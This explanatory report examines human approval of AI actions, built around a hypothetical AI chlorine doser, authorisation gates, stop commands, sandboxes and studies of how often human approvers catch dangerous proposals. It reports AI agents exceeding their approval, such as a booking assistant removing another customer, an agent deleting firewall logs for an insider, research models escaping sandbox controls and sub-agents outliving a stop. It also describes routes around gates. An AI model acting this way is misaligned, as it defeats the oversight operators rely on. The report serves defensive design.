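| 1B | Helps the person choose a decision or action | Full |
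| 2A | Carries out actions under the person's direction | Full |
| 2B | Decides and acts under the person's supervision | Partial |
| 3A | Decides and acts, with the person as a safeguard | Limited, after an alert |
| 3B | Decides and acts without supervision | None during operation |

The daytime doser resembles level 1B or 2A, depending on whether the operator or the software sets the approved dose. The levels describe a design and help determine what evidence its developer should provide, but they do not specify for an airline which actions need approval. The paper's detailed guidance covers levels 1 and 2 and is not binding law, though EASA's November 2025 proposal on AI trustworthiness was a step towards formal rules.

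On 16 November 2024, US President Joe Biden and Chinese President Xi Jinping affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. This political statement creates no treaty obligation, has no means of verification, and covers only the decision itself. An AI system could still filter the warning data that a president sees, and a false warning could leave the president with minutes to decide. The 2022 US *Nuclear Posture Review* had gone further by committing to a human in the loop for actions critical to informing or executing the president's decision. For other weapons, US policy requires appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force, which need not mean approval of each strike.

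### Criteria for requiring approval

The texts differ in legal force and in what triggers approval:

| Rule | What it calls for | Binding? | What has to wait for a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 14(1) to (4) | Ability to monitor, override and stop | Yes, once the high-risk duties apply | Nothing specific |
| AI Act, Article 14(5) | Confirmation by two people | Yes, with exceptions | Action on a remote biometric match |
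| CISA and partners | Human involvement, intervention points and accountability | No | Critical decisions, as each operator defines them |
| Singapore's framework | Approval at checkpoints | No | High-stakes or irreversible steps |
| EASA's levels | Authority that varies with the level | No | Actions that the design leaves to the person |
| US-China statement | Human control | Politically only | The decision to use nuclear weapons |

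Severity runs through nearly all of them, and Singapore's framework adds reversibility. Speed and uncertainty come out more clearly in the four oversight modes that Sharma and Pursiainen propose for critical infrastructure:

- Fully automated, with the human out of the loop: for routine or split-second actions, such as balancing electrical loads within milliseconds, where people are too slow to help.
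- Human on the loop: for predictive maintenance and steady operation.
- Human in the loop: for high-consequence decisions, such as reconfiguring a network to restore service.
- Human in command: people set the goals, limits and escalation thresholds, especially in a crisis that nobody planned for.

Sharma and Pursiainen assign load balancing to full automation, provided that the design and its safeguards assure safety, even though a grid failure can be severe. Severity alone therefore does not determine whether an action must wait for human approval. A person must also be able to make a useful decision before the delay causes harm.

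This suggests applying the criteria in order, starting with the time available. If it is too short for a competent person to decide, people have to make the decision in advance, by setting limits or installing a protective device. If there is enough time, severity and reversibility determine whether approval is worth the effort. Uncertainty is a reason to keep a person involved even in actions that usually look harmless, because they may cause harm in an unfamiliar situation.

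The same reasoning fits into a rough inequality. Approval is worthwhile for a class of actions if

p × c × H > r + d,

where p is the chance that a proposal is hazardous, c is the chance that the approver stops a hazardous one, H is the harm that would otherwise follow, r is the cost of a review and d is the average cost of delay, including good proposals that the approver wrongly refuses. H counts only harm that the works could not reverse and that other protections, such as the trip, would not have prevented. Uncertainty enters mostly through p, which nobody knows well for a new system. When time is short, d rises and c usually falls.

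### Five actions at the water works

Suppose the works' engineers have established that doses up to 2.0 milligrams per litre are harmless to drink, and that the normal dose is about 1.0. They could sort five actions as follows:

| Action | Harm if wrong | Reversible? | Time to decide | Uncertainty | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raise the dose from 1.0 to 1.1 in normal weather | Slight | Yes | An hour | Low | The doser, within fixed limits |
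| Raise the dose from 1.0 to 5.0 in a storm | Severe | Not once people drink the water | Ten minutes | High | The operator, before the change |
| Stop the pump when outlet chlorine is dangerously high | Under-dosed water | Mostly, by restarting | Seconds | Low, with a separate sensor | The trip, immediately |
| Restart the pump after a trip | Severe | Not once people drink the water | Hours, with the outlet closed | High until someone finds the cause | The operator, after an inspection |
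| Raise the overnight dose limit | Severe, and possible every night | The setting is, but not the doses already drunk | Days | High | An engineer, with a second engineer checking |

The system can stop the pump on its own, but a person must approve restarting it. A needless stop may leave some water under-disinfected, but the works can hold that water back by closing the outlet. A mistaken restart could send a second overdose into the pipes, and the restart isn't urgent, so there is time to wait for approval.

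The change to the overnight limit authorises every later dose up to that limit, even though no chlorine moves when the engineer saves the new setting. The operator may be asleep when the doser gives those doses. A rule that covered only commands to the pump would not cover this change.

The storm dose is the hardest to classify. Muddy water uses up chlorine, so the old dose may be too low while the operator decides. Ten minutes is enough to check a second sensor but perhaps not to call an engineer. The works should decide beforehand what the pump does if nobody answers.

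### How broad should approval duties be?

One argument for requiring approval of every action is that sorting actions in advance depends on foresight. Sharma and Pursiainen argue that infrastructure crises involve cascading failures and surprises outside the conditions for which designers trained and modelled an AI system. The engineers' list of harmless actions also depends on what they foresaw. If the flow meter reads twice the true flow, the pump adds twice as much chlorine as the water needs, and a dose of 1.8 on the screen is 3.6 in the pipe. An operator who knows that a main is closed for repair might notice that the flow reading is wrong.

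CISA and its partners add that operators supply context and that taking part in decisions keeps up their training, which matters in an emergency. An operator who approves doses every day is also more likely to know what a normal dose looks like. A rule requiring approval for every dose is easy to audit, because any unapproved dose is a violation.

However, the great majority of approvals prevent nothing. Suppose each review takes five minutes, one proposal in 1,000 is hazardous, and the operator catches half of the hazardous ones. The operator then spends about 167 hours reviewing 2,000 proposals for each hazardous dose stopped. The trip would have stopped some of those doses anyway.

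Now suppose the works requires approval only for doses above 2.0, which make up two of the 20 daily proposals. If the limit is right, these include all the hazardous doses, so the share of reviewed doses that are hazardous rises to one in 100. The operator then spends about 17 hours on reviews for each hazardous dose stopped. The operator could instead keep spending 100 minutes a day on reviews, which allows 50 minutes for each of the two proposals.

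Frequent requests may also reduce c, the chance of catching an error. CISA and its partners warn that false alarms add to operators' mental load and can lead to further mistakes, while Sharma and Pursiainen expect a continuous stream of alerts to delay responses. Governance specialists interviewed for IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs* say that human oversight is not a catch-all for managing risk. None of the rules above sets a minimum share of hazardous proposals that approvers must catch, so a works could comply with a broad approval rule even if its operator catches none.

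The case for narrower approval is stronger at this works, but it depends on the 2.0 limit being enforced. Software cannot enforce the limit if it relies on the same faulty flow meter as the doser. Until the works has an independent check on the flow, or a pump too small to exceed the limit, it has good reason to keep requiring human approval for every dose.

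## How does an authorisation gate work?

An AI system behind an authorisation gate proposes actions, but only a separate program, the executor, can send commands to the equipment. The executor accepts only proposals that carry a valid approval. At the water works, the gate checks each proposed dose, shows it to the operator and records the operator's decision. The executor then checks the plant again before it adjusts the pump.

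### One proposal, step by step

At 14:02 a storm is muddying the river. Mud uses up chlorine, so the doser proposes raising the dose from 1.0 to 3.0 milligrams per litre. It submits the proposal as a form with fixed fields:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Proposal number | 4127 |
| Equipment | Chlorine pump 2 |
| Present dose | 1.0 milligrams per litre |
| New dose | 3.0 milligrams per litre |
| Reason | River water four times as cloudy as at noon |
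| Valid only while | Pump 1 is off, the river is still cloudy and the two chlorine sensors agree |
| Answer needed by | 14:12 |

A program can compare 3.0 with a limit, which it could not do with a sentence such as "increase chlorine substantially". The form also gives the new dose, not the size of the increase, so the dose would still be 3.0 if a network fault delivered the command twice. Two deliveries of "raise by 2.0" would take it to 5.0.

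The proposal then moves through these states:

```
PROPOSED
  format, sender or limits are wrong      -> REJECTED
  all automatic checks pass               -> WAITING

WAITING
  operator refuses                        -> REFUSED
  doser sends a newer proposal            -> CANCELLED
  someone presses stop                    -> CANCELLED
  nobody answers by 14:12                 -> EXPIRED
  operator approves this exact proposal   -> APPROVED

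APPROVED
  someone presses stop                    -> CANCELLED
  two minutes pass                        -> EXPIRED
  plant conditions no longer hold         -> EXPIRED
  approval is valid and conditions hold   -> EXECUTING

EXECUTING
  executor marks the approval as used and sends the setting
  measurements match the new dose         -> DONE
  measurements do not match               -> FAULT: alarm, operator takes over
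```

A proposal that ends as rejected, refused, cancelled or expired leaves the old dose running.

The gate runs its automatic checks first. It rejects any dose above 5.0, the most the engineers would use in a storm, and any form that has missing fields or names an unknown pump. A dose of 50 therefore never reaches an operator who might misread it as 5.0 and approve it. The limits must be stored in the gate, where the doser cannot edit them. They catch only gross errors, so a dose of 3.0 passes whether or not the river is muddy.

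The operator then sees the present dose, the new dose and the current readings. The gate should build this screen from the form and take the readings directly from the sensors. If the doser wrote the summary, it could describe a threefold increase as a "small increase". At least one reading should come from an instrument that the doser does not use. If a second meter shows clear river water, the doser's own meter probably has a dirty lens, and the operator should refuse.

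The operator approves with a personal smart card and PIN. The gate computes a fingerprint of the form, which is a short code that changes if any character of the form changes (programmers call it a hash). The approval is a digital signature over several items together:

approval = sign(operator's key; fingerprint of the proposal, time of approval, one-use number)

The executor recomputes the fingerprint from the command it is about to send. If anyone has changed 3.0 to 4.0 in the meantime, the fingerprints differ and the executor rejects the command. The one-use number stops anyone from reusing the approval.

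This matters even more if a language model writes the commands. CISA and its partners note that engineers usually build randomness into these models, so the same input does not always produce the same output. If the model writes the command again after approval, the new command may differ from the approved one, so the executor has to carry out the stored proposal.

Approving a goal is also a much weaker safeguard than approving a change. In August 2026, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) drew attention to an AI assistant that a user had asked to book gym classes. The assistant altered the booking system to reserve classes further ahead than the rules allowed and removed another customer from a waiting list. The user had not explicitly approved the removal, and the assistant could not reverse it.

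The plant may change between approval and execution. Suppose the shift manager has responded to the same storm by starting pump 1 at 2.5 milligrams per litre. Running pump 2 at 3.0 would bring the total to 5.5, which is above the limit, although each setting alone is below it. The executor therefore uses its own connection to the sensors to check the conditions on the form immediately before it sends the command. Engineers have to choose these conditions carefully. If the form required the cloudiness to stay within 1% of its 14:02 value, almost every approval would lapse before use, and the operator would have to keep approving the same dose throughout the storm.

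Utilities have long used a smaller version of this sequence. In DNP3, a communication protocol for remote equipment, a control centre can first send a "select" message that names a switch, then an "operate" message. The remote device acts only if the two match and the second arrives within a time limit. This protects against garbled or delayed messages but does not involve a second judgement about whether to operate the switch.

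After execution, the gate needs evidence that the dose changed. A reply from the pump's controller shows only that the controller received the setting, and the chlorine line could still be blocked. The gate can check the flow in that line within a minute and the chlorine level at the outlet once the treated water arrives there. These measurements cannot replace approval, because by the time the outlet sensor shows an overdose, the water is on its way to people's homes. In an August 2026 statement from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) on AI models that had taken unsanctioned actions, its chief technology officer, Ollie Whitehouse, warned more generally that relying on detection alone after an incident would not be enough.

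The log should contain the proposal, the readings on the screen, the operator's identity and decision, the command and the result. Without the screen readings, an investigator cannot tell whether the operator ignored a warning or never saw one. The doser must not be able to change these records. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written with five other agencies, describes a hypothetical agent that installs security patches. A malicious insider asks it to install a patch and "clean up the firewall logs". The agent does both, because its permissions allow it to delete the logs.

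### Keeping the AI system away from the pump

The doser should hold no password or key for the pump. If it had one, the gate would be only a procedure that the doser normally follows, and a software fault or an intruder could bypass it. The Australian guidance gives the example of a procurement agent with broad access to an organisation's finances. An attacker who compromises a minor tool in the agent's workflow gains that access and can change contracts and approve payments. The logs look legitimate because a trusted agent carried out each step.

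The NCSC, part of the intelligence agency GCHQ, published interim advice on 20 August 2026, mainly about software agents that act with considerable autonomy. Much of it also applies to a doser. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems* describes the advice as a blog post that formal guidance will eventually replace. According to Turner, in *NCSC Publishes Interim Guidance on Agentic AI Security*, the NCSC wants each agent to have its own identity, only the permissions its task requires, and credentials with the shortest viable lifetime. The NCSC also suggests using a proxy, an intermediary program that adds the credentials to a request so that the agent never has access to them.

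A proxy of this kind protects the password, but if it adds the password to every request from the doser, the doser can still set any dose. The proxy becomes a gate only when it also requires a valid approval for the exact request.

Withholding the password may not be enough either. Some older industrial protocols, including the original version of Modbus, have no passwords, so a pump controller that uses such a protocol will carry out commands from any computer that can reach it. The works then needs a firewall or separate wiring so that only the executor can reach the controller.

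Indirect routes around the gate also need to be closed. Suppose the pump's own controller adjusts the chlorine to keep the outlet reading on target. If the doser could recalibrate the outlet sensor to show half the true level, the controller would add more chlorine without any command from the doser. For the same reason, the doser should not be able to edit the gate's limits or its list of approvers.

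### Why a prompt is not a gate

Suppose a supplier builds a doser around a language model, gives the model the pump's password and writes in its instructions: "Never change the dose without the operator's approval." This makes an unapproved change less likely, but if the model issues the command anyway, the pump will still change the dose.

*Agentic AI and Security*, an article on the software developer Martin Fowler's website, explains that a language model cannot reliably distinguish data from instructions, and that a label such as "this is for information only" offers no guarantee. At the works, a maintenance note that reads "operator has approved all storm doses" might be a record of last week's storm, or an attacker might have planted it. The model could mistake the note for an approval in either case, but a gate would check for a valid signature and find none.

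The instruction can also be lost during a long session. A model can work with only a limited amount of text at once, so software often compresses the earlier part. Turner reports that the NCSC warns this compression could remove important constraints, and that organisations may need to repeat critical instructions. A doser that has been running since Monday could lose the approval rule on Thursday. Even if the rule remains, the agent might not follow it. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners warn that agents based on language models may bypass system-level instructions to achieve their objectives.

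The NCSC's advice is "do not rely on prompting alone". Prompts are still useful for telling an agent what to achieve and when to stop and ask, and a well-instructed doser will send the operator fewer bad proposals. The works can test whether it also has a gate by making the doser send an unapproved command and checking whether the pump moves.

### When nobody answers

The operator may be too busy with a burst main to answer proposal 4127. The gate cannot treat silence as approval, so the proposal lapses and the dose stays at 1.0, which may leave pathogens alive in the water during a storm.

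"No answer means no change" is therefore only the start of a plan. The works might arrange for the following to happen:

- 14:07: the gate calls the shift manager.
- 14:12: the proposal expires and the pump goes to 2.0, the highest dose that the engineers have found harmless.
- Any time: if chlorine at the outlet falls below the minimum, a valve closes the outlet.

Nobody approves the step to 2.0 when it happens, so the engineers must approve it in advance, as a fixed response that the doser cannot alter. This dose may not completely disinfect very muddy water, so the plan also needs the valve.

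OpenAI applies a similar principle to its own AI systems. According to an opinion article in Gulf News, the company's rule for its most severe monitoring alerts is to pause the activity unless responders establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. Pausing when nobody responds suits most software. A water works cannot pause the supply of safe water so easily, so its engineers have to find a safe response to each hazard.

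Staffing affects how often proposals go unanswered. The NCSC suggests that organisations might first run autonomous agents during office hours, when more people are available to oversee them, and extend to nights and weekends once the controls have proved effective. The works could do the same with its gate. If proposals often expire during the day, they will probably expire more often at night.

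### How long an approval lasts

The proposal and the approval need separate time limits, one on how long the operator has to answer and one on how long the executor has to act on that answer. Without the second limit, a network failure at 14:06 could delay an approved dose until the connection returned at 20:00. The executor would then triple the chlorine even though the storm had passed and the water was clear.

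The second limit should be shorter than the time in which the plant can change significantly. Two minutes is ample for a pump that responds in seconds. A planned valve replacement might need an approval that lasts a week, which makes the check of conditions before execution more important because more will have changed.

A newer proposal should also cancel the older one. If the doser revises its proposed dose from 3.0 to 2.4 at 14:06, the operator must not be able to approve both. The gate should present the revision as a new item with its own button. If the number changed in the existing item, an operator already reaching for the button could approve a dose they had not read.

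Permissions can go out of date in the same way. The Australian guidance describes a customer support system that checks a component's access rights only at start-up. After an attacker takes over the component, the system still relies on the old decision and lets the component use sensitive account functions. The guidance warns against such stale "allow" decisions, so a gate should check permissions at each use. If the works withdraws an operator's authority at noon, the gate should refuse that operator's approval at 14:05, even if the operator logged in at 08:00.

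### Approving several actions together

During a storm, the doser might propose eight doses for the next two hours, one every 15 minutes. Approving all eight together would save time and let the operator see how the dose would change. If each dose is 0.3 higher than the last, each increase looks minor, but the dose rises from 1.0 to 3.1.

The last dose depends on a forecast of how the water will respond to the first seven. If the first increase has less effect than expected, the rest of the plan may be wrong. A batch approval should therefore list every dose, and the executor should check the conditions again before each one. If a check fails, the executor should cancel the remaining doses and ask the operator for a new decision.

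A bad item can also go unnoticed in a batch of good ones. In the patching agent example, the insider attached the log deletion to a legitimate update. At the doser's usual error rate, and if errors are independent, the chance that a batch of eight contains at least one hazardous dose is 1 − 0.999⁸, or about 0.8%. An operator who can only accept or refuse the whole batch must reject seven good doses to stop the bad one. Operators are under pressure to accept during a storm, so the screen should let them remove a single item. The doser should then recalculate and resubmit the later doses, because they may depend on the removed one.

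### Two-person approval

For the most dangerous changes, the gate can require two people to approve. The executor then checks for two valid signatures on the same fingerprint, from different people and both within the time limit. One refusal blocks the change. Neither person should see the other's decision before deciding, because they may copy it.

The benefit depends on how independent the two people's errors are. If m₁ is the chance that the first approver misses a hazardous dose, and m₂ is the chance that the second misses it given that the first has, then

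chance that both miss it = m₁ × m₂.

One approver who misses half of the doser's seven or so hazardous proposals a year lets through three or four. If a second approver also misses half, independently of the first, fewer than two get through. But if both look at the same screen, fed by the same faulty sensor, the second might miss 90% of what the first missed. Together they would then miss 45% of the hazardous proposals (0.5 × 0.9), so about three would still get through. The works would do better to give the second approver a different task, such as testing a water sample by hand.

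Two-person approval also blocks more good doses. If each person wrongly refuses 2% of them, the pair wrongly refuses about 4%. A works with one operator at night cannot use it unless the second person can approve remotely, with enough information to make a real decision. Two-person approval makes most sense for changes that are both severe and slow, such as raising the overnight dose limit.

### Who may approve, and who may stop

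The gate needs a list of who may approve what. At the works, the operator might approve doses up to 3.0, while higher doses also need the shift manager's approval. An engineer who proposes a new overnight limit should not also be able to approve it.

The AI system must never count as an approver. Some software agents can operate a computer's screen and mouse, so an agent running on the operator's workstation while the operator is logged in could press the approve button itself. The smart card helps only if the operator has to touch it or enter the PIN for each decision. A separate device for approvals would be safer.

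The gate should also check who is behind a request. In the patching example, the agent obeyed an insider who had no authority over the firewall, because it checked its own permissions, not the insider's. Security engineers call this the "confused deputy" problem. If a visitor to the works persuades the doser to propose a higher dose, the dose should still not rise unless someone on the list approves it.

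In separate guidance in May 2026, the NCSC urged organisations to decide before deploying an agent who owns the system, who approves its access, who monitors its behaviour, who reviews incidents and who can stop it, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Publishes Guidance on Securing Agentic AI Use*.

More people should be able to stop an AI system than to approve its actions, because a wrong approval can injure people, while a needless stop usually just creates some manual work. In a comment printed with Professional Security's *NCSC, comments on agentic AI*, Harshil Parikh of the software security company Checkmarx argues that someone must be able to stop an agent "immediately, without a meeting". At the works, anyone on shift should be able to press the stop button, but only the shift manager should be able to restart the doser.

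### What a stop command has to reach

Suppose the operator has approved a batch of doses at 14:00, 14:20 and 14:40, rising from 1.5 to 2.5 to 3.5. At 14:10 the operator sees that the river is clearing and shuts down the doser. If the stop ends only the doser's own program, the executor still holds the other two doses and will raise the dose to 3.5 at 14:40, half an hour after the operator shut down the AI system.

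The opinion article in Gulf News gives a similar example from business. Stopping an AI agent may not cancel a payment if the agent has already sent the instruction to another system. Someone watching a quiet dashboard could then think the problem is over while other services are still processing earlier instructions.

A stop at the works has to deal with commands in several places:

| Where the command is | What the stop has to do |
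|---|---|
| Waiting for the operator | Cancel the proposal |
| Approved but not yet carried out | Cancel the approval |
| In the pump controller's own timetable | Clear the timetable |
| In a program or second agent that the doser started | End that program and cut its network access |
| Already carried out | Show the operator the present dose, so that the operator can correct it |

The programs in the fourth row are the easiest to overlook. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners note that some agents can create sub-agents for parts of a task, and these may continue after the original agent has stopped. The NCSC recommends that organisations always be able to "pull the plug" on an agent. Turner reports that this may mean restricting the agent's network access and interrupting its connection to the model, as well as ending its process. Once that connection is interrupted, a sub-agent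 that depends on the same model can no longer decide what to do next, but a simple script it has already started could keep sending commands because it does not need the model.

The executor can use a stop number to reject commands from forgotten programs. Every approval carries the current number, say 41. Pressing the stop button raises the number to 42, and the executor then rejects anything marked 41. This works without tracing old commands to their source or counting them. The link between the button and the executor could also break, so the button can send a "carry on" signal every ten seconds, and the executor can stop accepting commands when the signal is missing.

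After the AI system stops, the pump continues at the last dose. If that dose is hazardous, the operator also needs a direct way to lower it, through a connection that still works after the stop. Cutting off the whole control room's network would stop the AI system but leave the operator unable to see the chlorine level.

When the doser restarts, the gate should discard the old queue. The doser proposed the doses for 14:20 and 14:40 in response to a storm that is over, and it can propose new ones from current readings.

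### Industrial gates and permission prompts

Industrial plants can separate an AI system from the equipment more completely than most software companies can. CISA and its partners describe this with the Purdue Model, which arranges a plant's equipment and computers in levels. Sensors and pumps are at level 0, their local controllers at level 1, the systems that supervise them at levels 2 and 3, and the business networks at levels 4 and 5. Predictive models typically work at levels 0 to 3, and language models at levels 4 and 5, where they may use data exported from the plant.

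The works could export its readings through a one-way link, a device that physically lets data out but not in. A language model on the business network could then analyse the river data and advise on doses, but it could not send commands to the pump. Its advice would take effect only when an operator typed a dose into the control system.

This is stronger than a software gate, because no fault in the model can create a route that the hardware lacks. However, the operator might type 30 instead of 3.0, so the automatic limits must also apply to human entries. Typing also means that the command is no longer tied to the exact proposal. If the plant makes 20 dose changes a day, a predictive doser inside its network, with a gate in front of the pump, may be more practical.

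A software agent usually has direct access to the things it can damage. A coding agent on an engineer's laptop writes and runs programs, often with access to the engineer's files and passwords. Before it runs a command, it may show a permission prompt asking the engineer to allow the command once or to allow similar commands from then on. Allowing similar commands saves time, but the permission can remain in place after it is no longer appropriate. Frequent prompts encourage people to approve commands without reading them.

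The prompt may not show what the engineer needs to know. NVIDIA explains in its developer guidance that an application can inspect an agent's command before it runs, but has no visibility into any further process that the command starts. For example, an engineer who approves the prompt "run update.py" may see only the file name, even if the agent has just written that script and it deletes a database. A permission prompt could reduce this problem by showing the script and binding the approval to a fingerprint of it, but the engineer would still have to work out what the script does.

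The doser is easier to control because it has few possible actions. Each proposal sets one number for one pump, so engineers can define limits and choose the readings an approver needs. A coding agent can run almost any program, and nobody can write a limit for every one. Approval works better for actions that take effect outside the agent's workspace. The Isle of Man Cyber Security Centre advises requiring explicit approval before an agent sends external emails or deletes data. An email server that holds the agent's messages until a person releases them would be a gate in the full sense, because the agent could not send them by ignoring a prompt.

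The NCSC's advice also puts the barrier outside the agent. It recommends always running agents in a sandbox, a restricted environment that controls what they can reach, and blocking network connections by default. A proxy can then require manual approval for communications beyond the agreed boundaries. The NCSC ranks network restrictions on four levels, starting with unrestricted access. The strictest level, which resembles the separate network at a plant, allows no external network access and runs the model locally.

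Sandboxes can fail too. Gulf News recounts OpenAI's disclosure that in July 2026 its research models bypassed controls meant to keep them off the internet during cybersecurity tests. They then compromised parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The models were running with reduced safeguards, so the incident does not show how often ordinary products would escape, but it supports the NCSC's recommendation to use several layers of isolation and check their configuration regularly.

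Both kinds of system can be used at the same works. If an engineer there uses a coding agent on a laptop that can reach the pump controller, the agent may be able to reach it too. The doser's gate would not stop a command from that laptop unless the controller accepted commands only from the executor.

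## Do human approvers catch dangerous recommendations?

Human approvers catch some dangerous recommendations, but in several experiments they caught fewer than half. In one large test, people refused about one in seven of the dangerous commands planted by the researchers. In a smaller test, they stopped about six in ten unwanted actions. People tend to do worse when errors are rare and when they have already approved many requests. Most of the evidence comes from students, paid testers, drivers, pilots and doctors, so it can indicate what weakens an operator's check, but not how often operators in a particular control room would catch errors.

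### Approval rates and miss rates

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users of Claude Code, the company's coding agent, accept 93% of permission prompts. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports 97%.

Such a high rate may mean that people approve without reading, or that nearly all the requests were sound. Suppose p is the share of proposals that are hazardous, f is the chance that the approver refuses a sound proposal, and m is the miss rate, the chance that the approver lets a hazardous one through. Then

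approval rate = (1 − p)(1 − f) + p × m.

At the water works, p is 0.001, so an operator who catches every hazardous dose approves 99.9% of proposals and one who catches none approves 100%, assuming neither refuses a sound dose. Monthly approval rates would barely distinguish them, because even the perfect operator would refuse nothing in more than half of all months.

*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes an automated reviewer at OpenAI, a second AI agent that decides whether a coding agent may act outside its sandbox. The reviewer approved 99.1% of real requests, a higher share than Claude Code's users approve. It also refused 90.3% of artificial test cases in which an agent went dangerously beyond what its user wanted.

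Anthropic has some evidence that people read permission prompts less carefully than other requests. When Claude Code presents a plan for a whole task, users reject 39% of the plans. However, a user may reject a plan because it is clumsy rather than dangerous. To measure how often approvers miss bad requests, researchers have to plant requests they know are bad and count how many are approved.

### Tests with planted errors

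Anthropic tested whether people catch dangerous commands with 1,053 paid professional testers hired through a research vendor. They worked with Claude Code in an environment built for the study. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. The command never ran, whatever the tester answered. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

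Anthropic's automated check blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. The company published the comparison to explain why this check would replace manual approval by default, so it had an interest in the result. The testers weren't risking their own code, and an operator whose family drinks the water might read more carefully. But the testers knew they were being evaluated, and the dangerous commands were meant to be obvious.

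The same figures show that a second check can add little. The testers caught only six of the 116 commands that the automated check missed, about 5%, so requiring both to approve would have stopped 943 commands instead of 937. A water works that adds an operator behind an automatic check should therefore measure what share of the check's misses the operator catches, which may be much lower than the share the operator catches overall.

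*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) found a much higher catch rate. In the study, 113 people without professional software backgrounds supervised an AI agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. Yan's published figures imply that people who approved each action separately blocked about 60% of those seven.

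The participants had first judged examples of the same kinds of action, and more than a third of the requests they saw were bad. Anthropic's testers saw one bad command in a whole session. The two studies differ in too many ways to isolate the cause. The water works is closer to Anthropic's study in how rarely bad requests appear, averaging one hazardous proposal every 50 days.

Anthropic examined Claude Code sessions that its safety systems had flagged in May and June 2026. It found serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of those with the automated check. These data from ordinary use are harder to interpret because the company did not assign users to the two modes at random, so the groups may have been doing different work, and because an AI model graded the harm.

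Many users avoid the prompts altogether. According to Anthropic, a quarter of interactive sessions start with permission checks bypassed. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports about agents and files and found that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases the agent's actions were approved automatically, and in 31 the prompt did not make the command's effect clear, with some overlap. Because these figures cover only reported problems, they do not show how often approvals go wrong. Operators could not switch off a well-built approval gate in this way, but they could still approve every request.

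It is also unclear why people stop checking individual steps. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, suggests that repeated approval may come from habit, fatigue or the need to keep work moving rather than from growing trust. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* reports that experienced users let the agent run without approving each step but interrupt it more often during complex tasks. Some of them have probably shifted from approving steps to supervising the agent, which an approval rate would not show.

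### Pilots, doctors and drivers

In a 1999 experiment on automation bias by Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, students monitored instruments in a simulated flight task, some with a computer aid and some without. The aid was usually right but sometimes missed an event or gave a wrong instruction. When the aid missed an event, students using it responded 59% of the time, compared with 97% for students without one. When the aid gave a wrong instruction, students followed it 65% of the time, although the other instruments were accurate and in view.

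Professional experience did not remove the problem. In a study published in 1998, Mosier and colleagues tested 25 airline pilots in a simulator, where a warning message falsely reported an engine fire. The pilots who dealt with it shut down the engine, although the other indicators were normal, and most later remembered seeing further signs of fire that had not been there. In an investigation, an operator may sincerely but wrongly report having checked a second sensor, which is another reason to log what was on the screen.

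Wrong suggestions also mislead radiologists, including experienced ones. In a 2023 experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from an AI system. When the suggestion was correct, radiologists at every experience level rated about 80% of the images correctly. When it was wrong, the least experienced rated about 20% correctly and the most experienced about 45%.

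Like these professionals, a control room operator is trained and can check other readings. However, wrong suggestions were far more common in the studies than they would be at the water works. In the mammogram experiment, the suggestion was wrong in 12 of the 40 main cases. The operator might also have an hour to decide about a dose, whereas the pilots were flying an aircraft.

In the best-known driving experiment, reported in 2018 by Victor and colleagues at Volvo Cars and partner organisations, 106 drivers on a test track supervised a car that steered and braked by itself. After about half an hour of reliable driving, the vehicle in front moved out of the lane and revealed a stationary dummy car or a garbage bag, which the automated car did not avoid. Of the 76 drivers in the main comparison, 21 (28%) hit the object. *Why it's hard for humans to have the final say over AI*, in The Straits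 Times, gives the figure as "almost 30 per cent".

These 21 drivers were looking at the object when they hit it. The researchers had explained the car's limits to some drivers, and reminders kept drivers' eyes on the road and hands on the wheel. The drivers who crashed seem to have expected the car to handle the object. Similarly, an eye-tracker at the water works might show that the operator looked at the chlorine reading, but not that the operator saw any need to act.

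The Volvo drivers were supervising, so the result applies more directly to a doser running overnight than to one that needs approval before it acts. *Hazard perception in manual and hands-off Level 2 driving*, a simulator study, also found that drivers responded to hazards significantly later with automation than when driving manually. An approver has more time, but still has to recognise when a usually reliable system makes a wrong recommendation.

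### Are people and AI better together?

In *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) combined the results of 106 experiments that each measured the performance of people alone, an AI system alone and the two together. They report differences as Hedges' g, which is roughly the difference between two averages divided by the spread of individual results.

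Combinations of people and AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64) but worse than whichever of the human or the AI was better alone (g = −0.23). The second figure is the relevant one for an organisation that cares only about average performance, because it could use the better performer alone.

The result depended heavily on who was stronger. Where people were better than the AI system, the combination beat both (g = 0.46). Where the AI system was better, adding a person made the result worse than the AI system alone (g = −0.54). One of the experiments used the same design for several tasks:

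| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifying bird images | 81% correct | 73% correct | 90% correct |
| Detecting fake hotel reviews | 55% correct | 73% correct | 69% correct |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at judging when to trust an AI system. People who were barely better than chance at detecting fake reviews could not tell which of the system's answers to reject.

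Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the analysis for generative AI, using AI agents to find papers and extract the numbers. The October 2026 run covered 420 papers, almost none of which were in the first analysis. People working with AI again did better than people alone (g = 0.53) but worse than the better of the two working alone (g = −0.35). The second comparison uses only 171 of the 1,955 results, because most experiments did not test the AI system alone. The researchers themselves checked samples of 30 papers at each main stage, which they call a sanity check, so the data may still contain errors.

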